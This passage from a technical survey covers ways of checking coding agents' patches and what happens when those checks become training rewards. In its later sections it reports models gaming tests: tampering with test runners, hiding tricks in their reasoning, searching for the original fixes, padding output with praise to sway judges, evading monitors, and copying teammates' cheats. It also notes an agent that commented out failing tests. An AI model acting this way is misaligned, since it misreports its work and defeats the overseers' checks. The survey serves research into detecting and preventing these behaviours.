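| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| By DeepSWE's generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| By DeepSWE's judge | 53.2% | 66.2% |
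| By the new judge | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Part of the improvement came from the judge's ability to read longer logs. A judge limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the logs, while one with 128,000 could score 99.5%. *SWE-World* (2026) improved its judge by having it predict a detailed test report before giving a verdict. With eight attempts per problem, that judge raised the solve rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with 59.4% for R2E-Gym's judge.

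Neither result shows that tests are unnecessary. Shum and colleagues didn't combine their judge with tests, so the combination might have done better still. But a team with a weak judge and weak tests might gain as much from improving one as from combining them.

### Criteria written for each task

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) combines many small verdicts from a single judge. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the project and writes a list of criteria for the task. These cover whether the patch changes only what it needs to, meets the request, avoids tricks such as weakened tests, and should behave correctly when run. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). GPT-5 then marks each criterion as met or not, and the patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

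The judge receives the task, the criteria and the final patch, but not the log. Raghavendra and colleagues left out the log because R2E-Gym found that an agent's reasoning can sway a judge.

| How one of 16 patches was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
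| By a judge without criteria | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By a judge with criteria | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By a perfect chooser | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The criteria raised a judge's score by 3.5 to 4 points. Choosing patches with the tests, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote, was barely better than picking the patch most similar to the others without judging the code. That fits R2E-Gym's finding that many generated tests don't distinguish right patches from wrong ones. The study didn't combine the criteria with tests, so it doesn't show whether using both would correct wrong choices made with either alone, as combining R2E-Gym's checks did.

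A weighted average is good for ranking patches but risky for deciding whether to accept one. If a task's criteria have a total weight of 40, a patch that fails one must-have criterion can still score 37, or 92.5%, even if that criterion was the whole point of the request. FrontierCode avoids this with its blockers, and Anthropic's application builder avoids it by setting a separate minimum for each score.

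The study also looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 70% on the criteria. Of the criteria these patches failed, 54% pointed to something useful, such as a missed root cause or an untested edge case. The other 46% were no help, often because they demanded one particular solution. GPT-5 did both the original grading and this sorting, so the split is approximate. Still, it suggests that passing code with a low score should go to a person for review rather than be rejected automatically.

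### Filtering what reaches a person

Google has studied combined checks as a way to save reviewers' time. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, describe a sequence of filters around an agent that repairs bugs:

1. A model reads the bug report and predicts whether the agent can fix the bug. If the chance looks too low, the agent doesn't try.
2. After an attempt, a program builds the code and runs the related tests.
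3. A simple rule discards the attempt if the agent's own last test run failed.
4. A model writes a specification of a good fix from the bug report and the original files. A second call to a model judges the patch against this specification.

On 174 human-reported bugs, 11% of the agent's attempts passed a hidden test. Skipping unpromising bugs alone raised the success rate among the remaining patches to 21%, and checking the patches alone raised it to 29%. Doing both raised it to 35%, or to 53% at a stricter setting, where a reviewer would read about two patches for each good one instead of nine.

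The filters don't repair any additional bugs, and the strict setting offers patches for fewer bugs. The third filter looks especially wasteful, because 45% of the stages that ended on a failing self-test in FeatureArc passed the hidden tests. In a live trial on 198 crashes caused by missing values, checking the patches raised the success rate from 38% to 62%, as judged by people who decided whether each fix was correct.

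### A judge that Spotify added and later removed

Spotify uses a coding agent called Honk to make the same kind of change across thousands of software components. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), programs first format, build and test the agent's code. A model then compares the diff with the original instructions, without seeing the agent's report. If any check fails, the agent can't open a pull request.

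Over thousands of sessions, Spotify's judge vetoed about a quarter, and in half of those the agent then corrected its work. The most common reason for a veto was that the agent had gone beyond its instructions, for instance by refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests. Spotify hadn't yet measured the judge's accuracy, so it didn't know how many of the vetoes were right.

By March 2026, Spotify had removed the judge. According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), two Spotify engineers said that it had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes. As models improved, instructions telling the agent to verify its work were enough. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, gave a more favorable account. He said that the judge had raised the success rate of pull requests from roughly 20–30% to 80%, but that better models had made it unnecessary. He gave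 these figures from memory, and Spotify changed much else in the system over the same period.

The two accounts are compatible, because the value of a veto depends on how often the builder is right. The reviewer in the invented example rejects 10% of right patches and 70% of wrong ones. If half of the builder's patches are right, only one in eight vetoes is of a right patch. If 95% are right, nearly three in four vetoes are of right patches, even though the reviewer's rejection rates are the same.

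Spotify kept the checks that run code and moved them out of the environment where its agent, Honk, works. Honk opens a pull request only after all the checks pass. This matters because early versions of Honk had commented out failing tests and downgraded Java to make builds pass.

Spotify has relied on automated acceptance for years. In *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, the company reports more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most of them merged without human involvement. Many came from fixed scripts that predate Honk, so the total is weak evidence of how safe it is to merge an agent's work unread. Developers have 76% more pull requests to review than before, and Spotify wants them to focus on the changes where human judgement matters most.

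### A practical sequence

No study has tested a complete sequence of checks against the alternatives. The sequence below combines steps that have worked separately, with the query-limit fix as an example of what each step would have found.

| Step | Result for the query-limit fix | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria before the work starts | "With 500 matching findings, the page lists 500 after a refresh" | Partly evidence: judges with criteria chose better patches, but nobody compared early criteria with late ones |
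| Take the diff from version control | One default has changed from 100 to 20,000 | Judgement: the builder can't alter the comparison |
| Rerun the tests in a clean copy | The tests pass | Evidence: agents in the finite-element study sometimes changed their code after testing it |
| Check the report claim by claim | "See all" needs a record of the page being loaded | Evidence: FaithDetector caught more false claims this way than a single general question did |
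| Inspect the final state | The page lists 100 findings | Evidence: OpenComputer's checkers, which read the application's data, did better than a judge that relied on screenshots |
| Record disagreements | The tests pass, but the page fails the criterion | Judgement |

The order depends mostly on how much time and effort each check takes. A failed build is enough to reject the work within minutes, so it makes sense to run programs before asking a model or a person to read anything. Placing the report after the diff and the tests is also a judgement call.

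When two steps disagree, the verdict should follow the more direct evidence, much as Veritas ranks the database above the conversation. The criterion here concerns what the page lists, so the page outweighs any number of passing tests. The results shouldn't be averaged, because five favourable signs and one broken page would still give a good score.

Some disagreements have no such answer, for example when a judge thinks a working patch misses the root cause. A person should decide these, and the record should include the decision. After a few months, the team can see which check was usually right and remove one that mostly blocks good work, as Spotify did.

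Because this record covers only disagreements, somebody also has to examine a random sample of the patches that every check accepted.

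## What happens when the checks become the training reward?

A random sample of accepted patches shows how often a team's checks are wrong, as long as the builder stays the same, but using those checks to train the builder changes it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the high-reward attempts.

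A coding agent's reward usually comes from hidden tests based on an old pull request. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) explains that training reinforces any behaviour that earns the reward, whether or not it solves the problem. A wrong patch that passes the tests earns as much as a correct one, so the agent learns to write more patches like it.

In the invented example from earlier sections, a test pass raised the chance that a patch was right from 50% to 70%. Suppose training changes the builder's mistakes so that 80% of its wrong patches pass, instead of 40%. A pass then raises the chance only to 54%, even though the tests have not changed.

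A developer who sees only that a checker is accepting more of a model's solutions during training can't tell whether more of them are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares how often a checker accepted solutions with how often they were correct (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as test results). In runs where half of the accepted solutions were wrong at the start, acceptance rose while correctness fell. In runs where a tenth were wrong, both rose.

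### Agents trained on test results

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models on hard programming problems, using a test runner that the submitted code could tamper with. A program could stop the runner with a success code before the runner recorded a failure, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or add a settings file that turns failures into passes. A stricter grader blocked all three tricks but did not affect the reward.

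When the prompt described the tricks, the pass rate on the rewarded tests rose for all four models, while the pass rate on the strict grader stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. Cheating also emerged when the prompt didn't mention the test environment but the models had learned about it from documents earlier in training. The models' written reasoning was a poor warning of cheating, since in this second setting they hid or disguised the trick there in about 30% of the Qwen models' cheats and in nearly all of Llama's and Gemma's.

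Hu and colleagues supplied the knowledge of the tricks, so their experiment doesn't show how often models discover such tricks themselves. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes shortcuts that a model learned without being taught. Qwen-Turbo, trained on real bug reports, sometimes searched for the original pull request or other traces of the official fix. The team added a monitor that read each action log and lowered the reward for such behaviour. Between training rounds, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list.

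| Average on three SWE-bench variants | Trained on tests alone | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The first model looks better by almost eight points if judged by the tests alone. But the monitor that produced the last two rows was also used in training. If the second model had learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, passes that used the shortcut would count as clean.

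Faulty tests don't always do measurable harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or about 105 extra tests per task. After 400 training steps, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the original tests had rewarded many bad programs. Among the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, Zhang confirmed real bugs in about 48%.

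The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang therefore thinks the model was repeating old errors and hadn't learned to exploit the tests. Hu and colleagues' result likely differs in part because a trick against the test runner works on every task, while a gap in one task's tests helps only with that task. Zhang's models were also very small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and longer training might have changed the result.

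### When a model's opinion is the reward

A model can also earn a judge's approval with words alone. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts what a computer system would return after an agent's action, such as the output of a terminal command. Developers can use it to train agents without running the real system. During the simulator's own training, a language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

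The simulator learned to put praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team doesn't report how much the scores rose.

It made three changes in response:

- For some tasks, a program checked whether the prediction was correct. The team combined the judge's scores and the program's results in a ratio of 9 to 1.
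- The judge had to grade predictable content by exact match, so praise there earned nothing.
- The software passed only the prediction to the judge and removed the simulator's reasoning, which might also contain praise.

If the 9 to 1 ratio was a weighting within each score, the first change can't have been enough, because a wrong prediction that fully convinced the judge would still have received 90% of the maximum reward. Removing the reasoning takes away one way to persuade the judge, but the judge still had to read the predictions, which contained the praise.

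Length can have the same effect as praise. In *The Verification Horizon*, models that built web pages learned to write longer and longer code when the judge read the code and looked at screenshots. Their output stayed about the same length when the judge instead scored recordings of a program using the page.

A more accurate judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that scored medical and scientific answers against written criteria. The weaker one agreed with a panel of other models on 76–82% of verdicts, and the stronger one on 92%. In training with the weaker judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge reduced this gap, but throughout training it still gave credit that the panel would not have given.

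### Rewards that combine tests and a model's score

Tests usually give only a pass or a fail, so they can't distinguish a nearly correct patch from a hopeless one. Shum and colleagues therefore added their trained judge's score, between 0 and 1, to the test result:

- tests passed: reward = 1 + judge's score
- tests failed: reward = judge's score
- attempt unfinished: reward = judge's score − 0.5

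A patch that fails can never get a higher reward than one that passes, however highly the judge scores it. But if every attempt at a task fails, only the judge's scores distinguish them, so the builder learns from those scores alone.

The model trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the model trained with tests alone. Results on two other benchmarks show that the choice of judge matters.

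| Reward during training | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Tests alone | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Judge alone | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| A poorly calibrated judge | 21.0% | 15.0% |

A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the patches it scores at 0.9 are correct. The poorly calibrated judge was about as good as the better one at choosing the best of several finished patches, so a team that tested its judge only in this way wouldn't have noticed the problem. To choose among patches, a judge only has to rank a good one first, but when its scores are used as a reward, the score for every attempt affects what the builder learns.

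Shum and colleagues measured how many problems the trained models solved, but not whether the models had learned to exploit the judge. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this directly in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems where it could replace the function that runs the tests. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that ran at all earned 0.5. If a judge flagged a program as cheating, the model lost the 3 points.

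In theory, this should work. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a cheating attempt earns 0.8 points on average and an honest one earns 1.25, since about 35% of honest attempts succeed. By the same calculation, cheating again earns more points than honest work once the judge misses more than a quarter of cheats.

Most runs still ended in cheating. With a judge, the share of cheats that included an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that included a printed list of test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both additions made the judge slightly more likely to miss a cheat. In three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. The cheats evidently exploited weaknesses that all four judges shared.

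Wong and colleagues simulated judges whose errors were random. Even at 70% accuracy, these did as well as or better than real judges that were at least as accurate. A model can learn which kinds of cheating a real judge tends to miss, but random errors have no such pattern to learn.

Combined rewards have had mixed effects on exploitation. In *The Verification Horizon*, exploitation fell, according to the monitor's own count. In the coding runs of Wong and colleagues, it moved into forms that the judge missed. Evasion can be prevented, though, as shown in a task where the model had learned to invent facts for biographies. A simple judge made no difference, but a stronger judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier tasks, stopped the model from inventing facts.

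### Scoring the report separately

If the reward depends partly on what an agent says about its work, the agent can increase its reward by improving its report instead of its code. Yang and colleagues propose scoring the task and the report separately. To test such a system, an evaluator would change only the report and keep the work and its records the same.

In one of their cases, an agent reported that it had added a tooltip in seven places. In one of them, a chart button, it had added only the line that makes the tooltip code available. The wording of these three reports is invented:

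| Report | Task credit | False claims | Real results left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated: "All seven places now have the tooltip." | Same | 1 | 0 |
| Faithful: "Six places have the tooltip. The chart button still needs it." | Same | 0 | 0 |
| Over-hedged: "Some tooltips may be in place. Please check everything." | Same | 0 | 6 |

If the task credit differs between the rows, the report has influenced the judge's assessment of the code. The second report should get the highest reporting score.

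A reward that only penalises false claims can't achieve this, because the second and third reports contain none. With an imperfect detector, the third would even score higher. FaithDetector, the claim checker built by Yang and colleagues, wrongly flags about 2% of faithful claims. If these errors are independent, a report with seven true claims has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm, while an empty report has none. The builder is therefore safest saying as little as possible, so the score also has to give credit for stating the results and gaps that a reader needs to know.

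FaithDetector also misses about 13% of unfaithful claims. If its verdicts became a reward, a builder could improve its score either by telling the truth or by making the kinds of false claims that the detector misses. Yang and colleagues warn that training might therefore teach the builder to evade the detector. Neither they nor anyone they cite has tested whether such a reward makes reports more faithful.

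### Cheats that spread without training

An accepted cheat can influence other agents even if nobody trains them on it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with unmodified models. In most of them, agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, so agents again had to break the instructions to pass the faulty test.

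When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Many agents still cheated after seeing that an earlier cheat had been rejected. In one experiment, a model reviewed each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. For each cheat, another agent then saw it in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of those 172 agents (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if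 the record showed it as accepted.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, or that the record may show them a method that works. The second explanation would explain why many agents copied rejected cheats, since no honest solution could pass.

The effect differs greatly between models, and most of the experiments used only one, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in the study by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 used a trick in 85% of its submissions after seeing ten examples, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Cheating also depended on context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

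Vaid recommends labeling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

### Keeping one check out of training

If training against a check makes it unreliable, a developer could keep another check out of the reward and use it only to evaluate the trained model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a mathematics experiment in which this worked. The reward came from a small model that had been good at checking answers before training began, and GPT-4o separately graded samples of the trained model's answers. Judged by the reward alone, the trained model would have appeared to improve steadily, but GPT-4o's scores diverged from the reward after about 450 training steps and later fell steeply.

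The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with an example. Someone looking for a French speaker asks people to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it does speak French. Bob instead puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French. A passer-by who speaks no French gets the sentence from ChatGPT and wins the money. Bob's test is useless because people knew about it in advance and had a reason to prepare.

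According to the post, a reserved check also can't do much if sound models are rare. If 1% of models are sound, and a sound model is twice as likely to pass as an unsound one, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being sound.

Reserving a check has a cost, because the builder can't learn from it. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some checks are more useful in training and others in reserve. The coding experiments suggest how much the cost can vary:

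- In Zhang's experiment, training on the extra tests gained 0.20 points, so keeping them in reserve would have cost almost nothing.
- For Shum and colleagues, leaving the judge out of the reward would have cost 3 points on SWE-bench Verified.
- For the Qwen Team, leaving out the monitor would have cost about 20 points of clean passes, by the monitor's own count.

It therefore makes sense to train with a check that blocks a common shortcut and to keep out of training one that would add little to the reward. Hidden tests on new tasks or people who use the finished program are a better held-out check than a second model that reads the code, because that model may share the weaknesses of the judge used for the reward.

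Even a check kept out of training becomes less reliable if a team keeps retraining until a model passes it. Suppose the check passes 10% of bad models. If the team tries ten bad models and the check's errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass.
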